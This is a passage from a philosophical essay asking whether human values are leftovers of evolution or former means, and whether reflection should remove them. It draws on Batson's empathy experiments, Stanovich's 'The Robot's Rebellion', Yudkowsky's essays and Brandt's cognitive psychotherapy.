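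A drawback of the broader reading is that recomputation tests, which work by changing what people believe, would not detect an instrumental desire of this kind. Even if we assured the parent that she would feel fine if she walked away, she would still want to help. The experiments with spoiled food suggest changing how much someone wants the outcome instead. If a parent stopped minding her own misery, she would lose the desire to help her child if she were a hedonist and keep it if she were an altruist. But it is hard to see how anyone could do this without also weakening her other motives.

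The philosopher Armin Schulz defended Sober and Wilson against Stich in *Sober & Wilson's evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism* (2011), arguing that their case remains compelling, that some of Stich's concerns rest on a confusion, and that the others are too weak to establish all he wants. But in *Altruism, Egoism, or Neither?* (2013), Schulz described the evolutionary debate as at an impasse, because egoistic minds can evolve too.

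Piccinini and Schulz (2018), in *The Ways of Altruism*, suggest a way past this difficulty. Whether helping is advantageous depends on how closely related the other individual is, whether they will return the favour, and whether anyone punishes those who refuse. Animals often can't work all this out, so they need shortcuts such as "help offspring in need". This is a good argument against the idea that a parent calculates her advantage on each occasion. It has less force against Stich's hedonist, who relies on a single fixed link between helping and feeling better. Evolutionary reasoning gives us some grounds to expect a final desire for the child's good, but not enough to settle the matter without experiments.

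### Batson and Elaine

Batson's experiments concern strangers rather than children. They start from the finding that people who feel empathy (tender, compassionate feelings, in his usage) for someone in need are more likely to help. An egoist can explain this by saying that empathy is unpleasant and people help to make it stop. If so, they should be just as willing to leave as to help when leaving is easy.

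In a 1981 experiment, Batson and his colleagues showed female students a recording of an actress, which the students believed was a live closed-circuit broadcast of another student called Elaine. Elaine appeared to receive electric shocks at random intervals while she worked on a task. She was visibly distressed, and explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks. The experimenter then asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place.

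The researchers told some students that they could go home if they refused, and others that they would have to watch eight more trials. To vary empathy, they showed each student a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in, with answers either similar to or different from the student's own. If the student's favourite magazine was *Cosmopolitan*, the similar questionnaire listed *Seventeen* and the dissimilar one listed *Newsweek*.

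*Not for the Sake of Selfishness Alone*, a LessWrong essay, reports that similarity strongly affected whether students offered to take Elaine's place. Among students who were free to leave, 18% offered when she was dissimilar to them and 91% when she was similar.

| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| **Elaine seemed dissimilar** | 18% | 64% |
| **Elaine seemed similar** | 91% | 82% |

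Students who felt little empathy mostly left when they could, as the egoist predicts. Those who felt more empathy helped whether or not they could leave. With only eleven students in each group, the difference between helping rates of 91% and 82% is one person, while the difference between 18% and 91% is eight.

When Batson's team later described the shocks as "clearly painful but not harmful", even empathic students tended to leave if they could. He attributed this to a stronger desire to avoid pain. That is reasonable, since other desires can outweigh a final one, but it makes his hypothesis compatible with either result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises another doubt, since people can leave a room and still think about the person in it, and few would expect to feel better after abandoning their own mother. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easy participants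 thought it would be to stop thinking about the person. Empathy was still associated with helping when participants expected to forget easily. In 2018 McAuliffe and colleagues confirmed the link between empathy and helping with 680 people online, which addresses worries about small samples but provides little evidence about motives.

### Sadness about someone in particular

Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed a related explanation, that empathy makes people sad and they help to cheer themselves up. Batson's team tested this in 1989 by telling some participants that they were about to watch a video that would make them very happy. Empathic participants still tended to help. Sober and Wilson were not convinced by this result, which they found unsurprising because people are usually sad about something in particular. Someone who is sad about Elaine may know that a cheerful video won't relieve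 that sadness.

Batson answered that this just restated the escape explanation, which his experiments had already refuted. May (2011), in *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism*, thinks this answer fails. If people expect to stay sad after they leave, they have a selfish reason to help even when they are free to go.

But May argues that Sober and Wilson's explanation is not egoistic. They have to explain why only helping Elaine would satisfy people. They could say that people want to feel better and believe that only her rescue would achieve this, but that would be an odd belief, since people know many ways to cheer up. May compares an experiment in which people who have just heard a joke choose to watch a comedy. We would say that the joke made them want a comedy, not that they wanted any entertainment and mistakenly thought only a comedy would provide it.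 Sober and Wilson could instead say that people want to relieve this particular sadness by having Elaine helped. In that case her benefit is part of what people want, and egoists deny that anyone has final desires like that.

May's argument seems right about ordinary beliefs, but Stich's objection could make the odd belief plausible again. An inherited assumption that only helping relieves this kind of misery need not be sensible, and would persist even if someone offered a video or promised that the memory would fade. Batson's own account of where empathy comes from makes this a little easier to imagine. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), he suggests that concern for strangers, and even for pets, grew out of parental care. If parents had such an assumption about their children, it might extend to Elaine too.

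Nobody has independent evidence that people have this assumption, so a final desire for the other person's good remains the simpler explanation of Batson's results. Some rival explanations don't involve comfort. In another of his experiments, students read a note from a lonely newcomer called Janet and could offer to spend time with her. Empathic students offered more time, even when sealed envelopes ensured that nobody would know if they refused. According to the encyclopedia, some students may have believed that God would still know, and feared divine punishment. Others may have had a final desire to obey a rule about helping. If students can want a stranger's relief for its own sake, parents can surely want their children's good in the same way, so it is reasonable to keep treating parental love as an evolved end.

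### Fear of heights

It is unclear whether parental love is a final desire. Fear of heights is hard to classify because it seems to be partly inherited and partly a response to what a person believes. In the argument over rude managers, a commenter named Anna used this fear to challenge Yudkowsky's sharp distinction between evolution and the brain. She wrote that an ideal planner would have fixed goals, such as keeping their children alive, and disposable ones, such as wearing a seat belt. Her own fear of heights fits neither description. People acquire such fears easily, for evolutionary reasons. But her fear also depends on how dangerous she thinks a particular cliff is, and on whether she has been badly hurt in a fall, even if she knows that this height is harmless. She asked whether it was a final preference, a step towards avoiding harm, or an inherited "belief" that feels like an emotion.

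Yudkowsky answered that her example showed that the human mind is messy, not that it is hard to distinguish from evolution. Anna agreed that the two processes are distinct, but still doubted that motives could be divided between them.

We can partly classify fear of heights by asking how much of it would remain if the person no longer believed she might fall. Suppose a visitor to a tower rates her fear at 8 out of 10 on an open ledge, and at 5 on a glass floor that she is sure will hold. Her wish to get off the glass cannot be a means of avoiding a fall, because she doesn't expect to fall. She wants to get away from the drop for its own sake. On the ledge she has the same wish, and also wants to avoid being killed. People can want one thing both for its own sake and as a means, like a nurse who likes her work and needs the wages, so fear of heights is consistent with the definitions.

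The fear that a visitor still feels on the glass floor is a good candidate for an evolved end, if we count an inherited readiness to develop it. In 1960 Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk reported that most crawling infants refused to cross a sheet of glass over a visible drop, though later research suggests that this wariness develops with experience of crawling. Bad falls do not seem to be the usual cause. In a 1998 study of children in Dunedin, New Zealand, Richie Poulton and colleagues found that those who had serious falls between the ages of five and nine were, if anything, less likely to fear heights at eighteen. The fear isn't a former means, since the visitor probably never wanted to avoid drops solely because she had worked out that they were dangerous.

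Anna is right, though, that we may not be able to divide all of the fear between evolution and the person's own reasoning. Counting 5 points as inherited and 3 as coming from belief assumes that the two parts simply add up. If believing in danger amplifies an inherited response, as seems likely, we can't say how many of the 8 points belong to each. We can still find out whether any of the fear would survive a change of belief.

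### Likings learned from rewards

People form some likings during their lifetimes because of a reward, without ever having planned to get it. In 1988 Anthony Sclafani and Jeffrey Nissenbaum gave rats water in two flavours. When the rats drank one, a tube put starch directly into their stomachs, and when they drank the other, it put in plain water. The rats came to prefer the flavour that went with starch, and the preference lasted after the starch stopped. They could not taste the starch, and it seems unlikely that they drank to obtain it. A child may come to love her grandmother's dumplings in much the same way.

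A standard equation for learning, published by Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner in 1972, shows how this can happen without a plan. In a simple form, each experience changes the value V of a flavour by a fraction *a* of the gap between the reward *r* that follows and the present value:

new V = V + *a*(*r* − V)

If V starts at 0, *r* is 1 and *a* is 0.2, V rises to 0.2 after one meal, 0.36 after two, 0.488 after three and about 0.89 after ten. The reward changes only how much the child likes the flavour, and no term in the equation represents eating the dumplings as a means of getting starch.

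If the reward stops, the equation predicts that V will sink again, meal by meal. Telling the child that the recipe has changed should make no difference until she has eaten the new dumplings several times. An instrumental desire, by contrast, can disappear as soon as the person learns the truth. (Real preferences for flavours often last longer than the equation predicts.)

A liking of this kind is final, but it isn't a former means, because the child never wanted the dumplings solely for what they would bring. Whether it is an evolved end depends on how broadly we read the condition about inherited tendencies. Our ancestors gained nothing from liking dumplings, but they did gain from a tendency to like whatever had nourished them. If that is enough, nearly everything we learn to like is an evolved end, since the ability to learn also evolved. It seems better to require a tendency to like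 a particular kind of thing, such as nourishing food. The dumplings then qualify as "food that has nourished me" but not as "dumplings".

The same process may produce kindness. Piccinini and Schulz distinguish an inherited disposition to want to help from a desire to help learned because helping brought rewards. They count both as altruistic, but call the learned kind "nonclassical". In *The Evolution of Psychological Altruism*, they argue that selection favours an unlearned desire where helping has been reliably useful across generations, and a learned one where individuals can find out for themselves when it is useful. They also say the learned desire produces help for the sake of the helper, which could cause the confusion that Buller found in "in order to". The learning mechanism may have evolved because it benefited the learner, but someone who has learned to care about a neighbour need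 not be thinking of their own benefit.

Whether a value is a former means depends largely on what the learner was aiming at. If a toddler picks up clothes pegs to get praise, and later does it because she cares about the person who dropped them, her helping is a former means. It is not one if she never aimed at praise and the praise merely strengthened her liking for helping. The two histories may look the same to an observer.

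### Customs that work for unknown reasons

Customs can also be useful to people who do not know what they are for. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives an example in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Many peoples of the Amazon live on bitter manioc, a root that releases cyanide. Tukanoan women in Colombia remove most of the poison by scraping, grating and washing the root, separating the liquid from the solids, boiling the liquid, and leaving the solids for two days before baking them. A cook who only boiled the root would save hours every day and notice nothing wrong, because boiling removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness. But people who ate it that way could slowly poison themselves over many years. The Portuguese took manioc to West Africa without these methods, and chronic cyanide poisoning remains a problem in parts of Africa.

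According to Henrich, people copied their elders faithfully, and communities with better methods did better or had more imitators. So the practice has a function that explains why it spread, but it spread as a custom rather than a gene. A wish to prepare manioc in this way is therefore not an evolved end. It is also unlikely to be a former means of avoiding cyanide, because the women who have this wish never had that aim.

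The cook's own desire to grate and wash the manioc may be instrumental or final. If she wants food that is fit to eat and trusts her mother's method to produce it, her desire is an ordinary instrumental one, based on a true belief that she cannot explain. If she wants to do it properly because that is how her people do it, the desire is final. We could test which it is by giving her a harmless variety of manioc, convincing her that it was harmless, and seeing whether she still left it for two days.

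People seem prone to copy steps that serve no purpose they can see. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and small children how to get a reward out of a box, and included some useless actions in the demonstration. When the box was transparent and the actions could be seen to do nothing, the chimpanzees mostly left them out, but the children kept copying them. The children may have assumed the adult had a reason for the actions, or they may have wanted to do it the way the adult did.

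Chandra Sripada has proposed that people inherit a mechanism for acquiring final desires to follow whatever norms prevail locally, because ancestors who shared norms could coordinate. *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism* (Stich, 2016) uses this idea to show that the same desire can arise in two ways. Stich imagines a girl, Emma, who obeys her community's rules because she believes that God will punish her otherwise. Later she loses the belief but still wants to obey some of the rules, so her desire is a former means. Another child might have acquired the same desire through Sripada's mechanism, without ever fearing punishment. In that case the general desire to follow local norms would be an evolved end, while the desire to follow this particular rule would fit neither class.

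Stich applies the same reasoning to kindness. Batson's participants were American, and nearly all were students. If their concern for Elaine came from a local norm about helping, people elsewhere might lack it, and evolution would explain only part of why Americans have it.

### Status

Status appears to belong to both classes, since people probably inherit a desire for it and also pursue it for what it brings. Cameron Anderson, John Hildreth and Laura Howland reviewed the evidence in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (2015). They defined status as respect, admiration and voluntary deference from others, and distinguished it from power, money and belonging to a group. They found that people's health and happiness seem to depend on their status, that people watch for threats to it and react strongly to them, and that these patterns hold across cultures, ages, sexes and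 personalities. They concluded that the desire is fundamental and does not merely derive from a need to belong.

A universal desire for respect fits an evolved end well, although it could also be universal because everyone learns early that respect is useful. Bernardo Huberman and colleagues tested whether people want status when it brings no money, using an experiment in which the winner's reward was public applause. In 2004 they reported that participants in five cultures would give up some material gain for status. This comes close to a recomputation test, though participants who expected to meet again may have hoped to benefit from the others' good opinion.

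People also pursue status as a means. A shopkeeper needs a good name to get credit. But few people can ever have wanted respect solely for its uses, as a former means requires, because children mind being laughed at long before they think about careers. For most people, then, the desire for status is an evolved end that they also find useful, not a former means.

A lawyer may still want her colleagues' respect after she retires. She had always wanted respect from somebody, but at first she cared what other lawyers thought only because it could get her promoted. She now wants their respect for its own sake, and this desire probably grew so easily because she had already inherited an appetite for respect. A single value can therefore belong to both classes, but usually only if we describe it broadly, as a desire for respect, when we ask about her ancestors, and more narrowly, as a desire for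 lawyers' respect, when we ask about her own life.

### Counting the leftovers

The claim that most human values began as instrumental ones also depends on how we define "instrumental". All five values on the Alignment Forum's list, from survival to curiosity, are instrumental in the evolutionary sense, because they probably contributed to our ancestors' fitness. But few people ever wanted any of them solely as a means to something else, so none of the five is instrumental in the psychological sense.

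That list contains only values chosen because they look evolved. The table below uses a more varied set of ten, and its entries are judgments about typical lives rather than measurements.

| Value, wanted for its own sake | Did this desire serve ancestors' fitness? | Did an inherited tendency behind it do so? | Did most holders once want it solely as a means? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One's child's welfare | Yes | Yes | No |
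| Sex | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sweet food | Yes | Yes | No |
| Friendship | Yes | Yes | No |
| Status | Yes | Yes | No |
| Finding things out | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keeping a particular local custom | No | Probably | No |
| A dish or tune from childhood | No | Probably | No |
| Doing one's job well | No | Probably | Probably |
| Having money | No | Perhaps | Probably |
| **Total** | **6** | **9 or 10** | **2** |

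If "instrumental leftover" means a desire that spread because it served fitness, the claim is true of six of these values. If an inherited tendency behind the desire is enough, the claim is true of nearly all of them, but then it adds little to the fact that human minds evolved. If the term means a desire that people once had only as a means, the claim is true of two, pride in good work and the miser's love of coins. Even those are open to doubt, because people may have valued good work and coins for their own sake from the start.

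A different list would give different totals. Adding long-distance running, a second language learned for work, and the golf club that a man joined to meet clients and came to love would raise the number of former means. We could also split "doing one's job well" into a separate value for each trade, or combine friendship and status into "good relations with other people". There is no correct number of human values, so "most" means little until someone says which values they are counting and how finely they divide them.

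The totals also depend on the assumption that all ten values are final, which hedonists deny. They would replace the whole list, including parental love, with pleasure and the avoidance of pain. Both very probably spread because they served fitness, and nobody had to start out wanting either as a means to something else.

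## Should reflection remove values because evolution produced them?

Of the ten values we have just counted, six spread because they served fitness, including friendship and the wish for one's child to do well. An origin test aimed at evolved ends would remove all six. The best case for such a test is what we can call the *argument from unwanted fitness*:

1. People have their evolved ends because these served their ancestors' fitness, so evolved ends are means to fitness.
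2. On reflection, people do not want fitness.
3. People should drop a means when they do not want the end it serves.
4. So, on reflection, people should drop their evolved ends.

The claim that people do not want fitness is easy to defend. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an offer to kill you now and turn your atoms into whatever would best spread your genes. Anyone who wanted fitness above all should gladly accept, but almost everyone would refuse. In Read the Sequences' *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky describes people who care only about fitness. They would have no interest in sex with birth control, and they would eat because they had worked out that reproduction requires food. Grandmothers would look after their grandchildren, then kill themselves once they were too ill to be worth feeding.

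The argument also has some emotional appeal. A woman who learns that an advertiser created her taste for a brand may want to be rid of it, and an evolutionary explanation can make love look planted too. Yudkowsky recalls that he would once have seen the findings about parental grief as a sign that evolution was controlling people like puppets.

### A rule about one's own ends

The rule about dropping a means works well for instrumental desires, such as the wish to give penicillin, because all their weight comes from the desires they serve.

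Suppose we write a mother's utility as *w* × (her son's welfare) + *f* × (her fitness), where *w* and *f* are how much she wants each for its own sake. If she wanted her son's welfare only as a means to fitness, *w* would be 0, and if she then found that *f* was also 0, she would have no reason to look after him. But if she loves him for his own sake, *w* might be 10, and finding that *f* is 0 gives her no reason to lower it. If she has never cared about fitness and loves her son anyway, that is good evidence that her love was never a means to it. So the claim that people do not want fitness, which makes the argument attractive, also suggests that the rule does not apply to evolved ends.

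The rule is about instrumental desires, but evolved ends are "means" to fitness only in the sense that they had an evolutionary function. The argument therefore needs a broader rule, that people should drop any trait if they do not want the effect for which selection favoured it. This rule would apply to eyes and kidneys as well as to love, and nobody thinks people should give up their sight because they do not care about fitness. In *An Especially Elegant Evolutionary Psychology Experiment*, Yudkowsky points out that evolution is the reason there are any minds at all. If that made parental love suspect, he could equally accuse a supermarket cashier of seeing the groceries correctly only to maximise her fitness.

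Natural selection has no aims to pass on to our desires. This is a problem for a defender who could argue that desires, unlike eyes, have aims, and perhaps take their real aims from whatever produced them. In *Purposes*, a Minds Almost Meeting conversation with Robin Hanson, the philosopher Agnes Callard compares evolution to a hill. Rounder objects roll to the bottom and others stay higher up, but the hill has no goal of getting anything to the bottom. Hanson replies that people do have goals, and that we can predict those goals from the process that produced us. He is right that we often can, but a mother has no reason to stop loving her son just because her love was predictable.

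### The child born to work

The broader rule fails even when there really was a purpose. Suppose a couple have a daughter because they need someone to milk the cows. They bring her up to enjoy early mornings and physical work. When she is twenty, they sell the farm, and her mother tells her why they had her.

Her parents had a specific purpose, which no longer exists. By the broader rule, the daughter should give up her love of early mornings, and perhaps even her wish to go on living, because her parents wanted both for the sake of the milking. This is absurd, because she never shared their purpose. Her parents may need to rethink any plans that depended on her labour, but she can keep getting up at five. If a purpose her parents actually had gives her no reason to drop what she loves, it is hard to see how evolution, which has no purpose, could give her a reason.

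Now suppose her parents also taught her to fear towns so that she would never leave. She has good reason to get rid of this fear, because it keeps her from jobs and friends she wants and depends on false stories. She may also resent what her parents did, and this might spoil the early mornings for her. She might prefer not to enjoy what they trained her to enjoy for their own benefit. That preference would be her own, and a reflection filter would have to weigh it against her others. But it would be a response to how two people had treated her, like the woman's anger at the advertiser. Natural selection never deceived or exploited anybody, so it is much harder to justify resenting it.

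### Stanovich's rebellion

In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), the psychologist Keith Stanovich develops a more careful version of the worry. He follows Richard Dawkins in describing genes as *replicators*, which make copies of themselves, and living bodies as the *vehicles* that carry them. Stanovich says that we exist to make copies of our genes, though we like to think that they exist to make copies of us. A parent passes on half of their genes, and the share halves again in each generation, reaching one thirty-second by the fifth. He quotes Dawkins's remark that Elizabeth II was a direct descendant of William the Conqueror but quite probably carried none of his genes.

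Even if people are vehicles for their genes, they can want things that do not help those genes. The psychologist Susan Blackmore, in her review of *The Robot's Rebellion*, explains this with Stanovich's comparison to a Mars explorer. Signals take too long to reach Mars for engineers to steer the robot from Earth, so they give it general goals and enough intelligence to pursue them. Genes cannot control a person's behaviour from moment to moment either. In long-lived, complex animals, selection favoured flexible minds, which can pursue things that do nothing for the genes.

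Stanovich distinguishes fast, automatic systems from a slower analytic system that can overrule them. Stanovich and West (2000), in *Individual differences in reasoning*, propose that the automatic systems closely track what spreads genes, while analytic thinking mainly serves the goals of the whole person. They stress that the two usually agree. For example, we evolved to steer around obstacles, and we also don't want to walk into them. Stanovich wants reflection to find and overrule the minority of inherited responses that serve the genes against the person's own goals.

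This is a sensible aim, but it is not an origin test. Prospect's *What drives the human*, another review of the book, gives the example of sex with contraception, in which people get the pleasure they want and frustrate the "goal" of their genes. An origin test would remove the desire for sex. On Stanovich's view, people can keep it because it doesn't conflict with their other goals. The table compares the two approaches.

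| | Fits the person's other goals | Conflicts with them |
|---|---|---|
| **Evolved end** | Sex with contraception | Craving for fat where food is plentiful |
| **Not an evolved end** | Love of a card game | A smoker's craving for cigarettes |

An origin test removes everything in the top row, whereas Stanovich wants us to look for what belongs in the right-hand column. We can't reliably infer what belongs there from evolutionary history, since some choices that harm people have no obvious benefit for their genes. In his review of *The Robot's Rebellion*, the philosopher Sven Walter mentions people who prefer an insurance policy costing $80 a month to one costing $40 a month with a $400 yearly deductible. The policy they prefer costs $960 a year, and the other can never cost more than $480 + $400 = $880. Walter asks how such mistakes could benefit anyone's genes, but the buyer has reason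 to switch policies whatever the answer.

Finding a conflict between desires does not settle which one should give way. *Stanovich on CEV*, an online post, quotes a later book in which Stanovich discusses John, a smoker who wishes he didn't want to smoke. John can ask himself whether smoking or that wish matters more to him. If the wish matters more, he has more reason to see a doctor and stay out of smoky bars. If smoking matters more, the wish may fade. Stanovich does not assume that the more reflective preference must win. He compares the process to repairing a boat at sea, where the sailors have to stand on some planks while they replace others, and may be standing on a rotten one. *Higher-order preferences and the master rationality motive* (2008) describes the goal as "rational integration", or consistency between what people want and what they want to want. John can look for this consistency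 without knowing where his desires came from.

Stanovich does give some weight to a desire's origins, though. Blackmore describes his discussion of Huckleberry Finn, who wants to help his friend Jim escape from slavery but feels guilty about it. Stanovich sides with Huck's gut reaction of sympathy against the guilt he learned from the society around him, so he doesn't think we should always overrule an evolved response. He argues that the guilt is suspect because Huck acquired it without reflection. But that history can't fully explain why the guilt is more suspect than the sympathy, since Huck didn't acquire his sympathy by reflection either. The difference is that his sympathy would probably survive if he thought carefully about what slavery does to Jim, and his guilt would not. A desire's history can be a reason to examine it, but we still have to find out whether the desire survives that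 examination.

### Love from a process that does not love

Stanovich writes that we "rightly recoil in horror" from the idea that we exist to copy genes. Yudkowsky sees much less reason for horror, because he thinks parents love their children for the children's own sake.

In *The Gift We Give to Tomorrow* (Read the Sequences), Yudkowsky argues that an explanation of something complex has to start from something that is not already that thing. If we explained parental love by saying that a loving designer created it, we would still have to explain the designer's love. The explanation must eventually reach something that did not love. If having such an origin counted against love, no love could be acceptable, in humans or in anything else. He says the same about beauty. We may find flowers attractive because they were a sign of fertile land, but he thinks this origin does not make their beauty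 any less real.

Hanson raises a difficulty for this relaxed attitude. Learning that we are made of atoms does not make us doubt that we care about beauty, but he thinks that learning about evolution might, because it is unclear why selection would favour creatures who put so much effort into art. Perhaps what we really want is to impress people with our taste. Evolution can prompt this suspicion but not confirm it. If a collector loses interest in her paintings once she is sure that no visitor will ever see them, she probably wanted them as a means to admiration. We would have learned this from what she does, and it would be equally true if her love of painting had no evolutionary function. (Some philosophers also use evolution to challenge moral beliefs, but they are asking whether those beliefs are justified, not what anyone wants.)

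Suppose two people, Ruth and Sam, love music in exactly the same way and differ only in how that love evolved. They go to the same concerts, spend the same amount on tickets, and are equally moved by Bach. Ruth's ancestors sang together, those who enjoyed it formed closer alliances and had more children, and she inherited their love of music. In Sam's ancestors, selection favoured sharp hearing for speech, and his love of music is a by-product. An origin test would remove Ruth's love of music but not Sam's.

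Ruth seems to have no more reason than Sam to give up music. If she did, and biologists then found that they had confused the two family histories, Sam would have to stop listening and Ruth could start again, although nothing about their experience of music had changed. Scientists disagree about the origin of music, but few music lovers treat the answer as relevant to whether they should keep listening. In 1997 the psychologist Steven Pinker compared music to cheesecake, a treat for abilities that evolved for other purposes, while others think it evolved to bond groups or soothe infants.

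A defender of the test could say that, in real life, a difference in origin would probably come with other differences. Perhaps Ruth's love of music is stronger when she has an audience. That might well be worth knowing, but then we should look for that difference directly. By stipulation, the example includes no such difference, and the test still removes Ruth's love of music.

### What the filter would leave

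Of the ten values in our earlier table, the test would leave only local customs, a childhood dish or tune, doing one's job well, and having money. A mother who applied it would stop caring about her son but value money as much as before, which suggests that something is wrong with the test.

The result is worse if the test also removes any desire that comes from an inherited tendency with an evolutionary function. It would then remove nine of the ten, and perhaps money as well. If hedonists are right that people want only pleasure and the avoidance of pain, nothing would be left.

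The test would also threaten the desires that lead people to reflect. Someone might use a reflection filter because she is curious about herself, wants her desires to fit together, and cares how her life will go over the next thirty years. Curiosity is one of the six values that the test removes, and the other two desires probably owe much to selection as well. Stanovich and West describe analytic thinking as "clearly an evolutionary product". Hanson similarly says that if a creature chooses whatever seems good, selection will shape what seems good to it. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky responds "So what?" after admitting that people who find a life devoted to fitness dull are judging it by tastes that evolution gave them, such as a taste for novelty and challenge.

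Someone who took the test seriously could not respond this way. She would have to remove her curiosity, and then she might not care which of her other values failed the test. If she removed her concern for her own future, she would no longer mind whether her desires were good ones, and by the end she would have no reason to be pleased with the result.

One defense against this objection is that a procedure can be worth following even if it destroys the motive for following it. For example, a person can have good reason to take a sleeping pill that will stop them caring about anything for eight hours. But that person has a reason beforehand, such as wanting to be rested for work, whereas the reasons for using the test depend largely on evolved ends, which the test tells us to disregard.

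One might also say that standards of reasoning are abilities rather than desires, so the test does not remove them. This is a fair point about logic, since someone who had lost every evolved end could still notice a contradiction. But without some desire to resolve the contradiction, she might do nothing about it.

The most natural defence, exempting the desires that reflection needs, requires a reason for the exemption. If we exempt them because they are useful, or because we still want to have them after thinking about it, we are judging them by something other than their origin. A parent can give the same reasons for continuing to love a child.

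Blackmore agrees with Stanovich that there is no neutral standpoint from which to judge our values, but asks why we should side with the vehicle at all. Someone might instead put the whole ecosystem first, or the survival of human genes, or great science and literature.

Blackmore is right that we cannot justify the person's goals from a position outside all values. Yudkowsky imagines a "ghost of perfect emptiness", a mind with no values, and points out that no argument would persuade it to care about beauty or kindness. But someone who puts the ecosystem ahead of her own life is acting on something she wants, so Blackmore's alternatives are goals a person could have. Starting from a person's goals does not require that person to be selfish, or to care more about her body than about Bach.

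### Why people resist sugar

The craving for sugar seems to be the best evidence that people reject desires because evolution produced them. The craving is no longer useful, and many people wish it were weaker. Walter describes Stanovich's view that we should overrule the similar craving for fat in favour of a desire that serves us better, such as the desire for a healthy body and a long life.

Like the craving for sugar, the desire for a long life is very likely an evolved end, since our ancestors had to stay alive to have and raise children. If an evolutionary origin counted against the craving, it would also count against the desire for a long life, and we would have no reason to prefer one to the other. Dieters prefer health because too much sugar threatens other things they care about, including being alive to see their grandchildren.

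We can check this by changing the craving's effects while keeping its origin the same. Suppose a pill made any amount of sugar harmless. Most dieters would probably take the pill and order dessert, though their craving would have the same evolutionary history. Someone lost in the mountains with only sweets to eat might even be glad to find them delicious.

Suppose instead that the effects stay the same but the origin changes. Biologists discover that the human liking for sweetness spread by accident and never helped anyone reproduce. A person with diabetes would have just as much reason to resist a second slice of cake. Smokers are already in a similar position. Nobody's ancestors had more children because they craved cigarettes, but people try to quit for much the same reasons that they try to eat less sugar.

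Knowing where the craving for sweet things came from is still useful. Someone who understands why it persists may decide to stop keeping biscuits in the house rather than rely on willpower. They needn't try to stop liking sweet things, and can still enjoy cake at a wedding.

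## Should reflection remove desires that began as means?

People never adopted their evolved ends as a means to fitness, so an end's failure to promote fitness gives them no reason to drop it. A desire that began as a means is different, because the person took it up to get something else she wanted. The saver who lost her job at thirty put money aside because she wanted security. If she is now secure and still saves, we can tell her that saving was her own plan for becoming secure and that it has worked.

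The argument for removing her desire has four steps:

1. She began to want money solely for the sake of security.
2. She has security now, and more money would add almost nothing to it.
3. People should drop a means once it no longer serves the end they wanted it for.
4. So, on reflection, she should stop wanting more money.

This is a better argument than the one against evolved ends, because "means" has its ordinary sense here and the saver chose her purpose herself, unlike the daughter born to milk cows, who never shared her parents' purpose. The saver also never decided to value money for itself. If Mill is right, the association between money and what it buys grew without her noticing, so her love of money looks more like a slip than a change of mind.

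Still, the rule about dropping a means applies only if she wants money as a means now.

### What new information does

Suppose three people swim every morning, and each of them started because of a bad back.

- Ada swims because she believes it helps her back, and she is right.
- Ben swims for the same reason, but he is wrong. His stroke does nothing for his back.
- Carla's back healed years ago. She knows that swimming no longer does anything for it, and she goes because she loves it.

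Suppose a healthy back is worth 10 to Ada and to Ben, and the effort of getting to the pool is worth −1. Both think that swimming raises their chance of a healthy back by 0.3, which is worth 3, so the swim is worth 2 overall. When Ben learns that swimming doesn't raise his chance at all, the swim is worth −1 to him and he no longer wants to go. Ada keeps her desire because her belief is true, but she would lose it if her back healed, or if she learned that a short walk worked just as well.

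A reflection filter therefore needs no special rule for instrumental desires. It can correct people's beliefs and work out what they would want given their ends. The philosopher Donald Hubin describes a friend who wants only to make money and believes that Megamotors is a good investment. An adviser who knows that the stock will crash should not tell her to buy it, because she wants to know how to make money, not how to act on a false belief about it. A filter that kept Ben swimming out of respect for his wishes would make the same mistake.

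Now suppose Carla's love of swimming is worth 4 to her. Her swim is worth 4 + 0 − 1 = 3, and no fact about backs can change that, because her desire to swim is final. She might still stop going if she learned that the chlorine was damaging her lungs, but she would probably miss swimming.

The rule about dropping a means removes Ben's desire but not Carla's. To remove hers, the filter needs a further norm, such as "do not keep for its own sake what you first wanted only as a means".

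It can be hard to tell whether someone is like Ben or like Carla. A commenter on *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* suggests that the brain adds up the consequences of an act once, stores the answer as a "quasi-terminal value", and seldom revises it, rather than redoing the sum every time. Someone with such a value might sincerely say that she loves swimming, then lose interest once she had thought through what it no longer does for her. She is like Ben, but slower to respond. So it is worth reminding people of their old purposes, even when they say they no longer have any.

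### Should earlier purposes have priority?

One reason to accept the further norm is that the saver's younger self had a stake in what she became. At thirty, she wanted to be safe so that she could enjoy her life. If someone had told her that at sixty she would refuse to visit her sister because of the fare, she would have had good reason to prevent the change. Perhaps the filter should follow the younger woman's preference and remove the desire that began as a means.

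But if a boy of sixteen learns joinery only for the wages, he too has a reason to avoid coming to care about well-made joints, since he would then work more slowly and earn less. It doesn't follow that he should stop caring about them at sixty. His earlier desires were no better informed than his later ones, and probably less so. It is also unclear how far back we should go. The saver may have wanted security at thirty only because she had once wanted to impress her school friends, in which case the norm would count against security too.

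Someone might say instead that our final desires should change only for good reasons, and that association is not a reason. This rule is not specific to desires that began as means. It would remove far more than those, including the child's love of her grandmother's dumplings, which she never wanted as a means to anything. It would also allow people to keep a former means if they had thought it over and found good reasons to value it.

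### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

David Hume held that a passion is open to rational criticism only if it rests on a false supposition or leads us to choose means that won't achieve our end. His view therefore gives grounds for criticising Ben but not Carla. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare contrast this view with Richard Brandt's. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt argued that even a final desire may fade if people bring the right facts to mind often and vividly enough.

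Brandt called this process "cognitive psychotherapy", although it does not require a therapist. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, sets out its definitions, and Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, describes the information it uses. Applied to the saver, it would go roughly as follows:

1. She checks that her desire is final by putting aside all thought of what money will lead to and asking whether she still wants it.
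2. She gathers the relevant information from the science of her day, publicly accessible evidence and logic. A fact is relevant if thinking about it would affect this desire in particular, rather than her desires in general.
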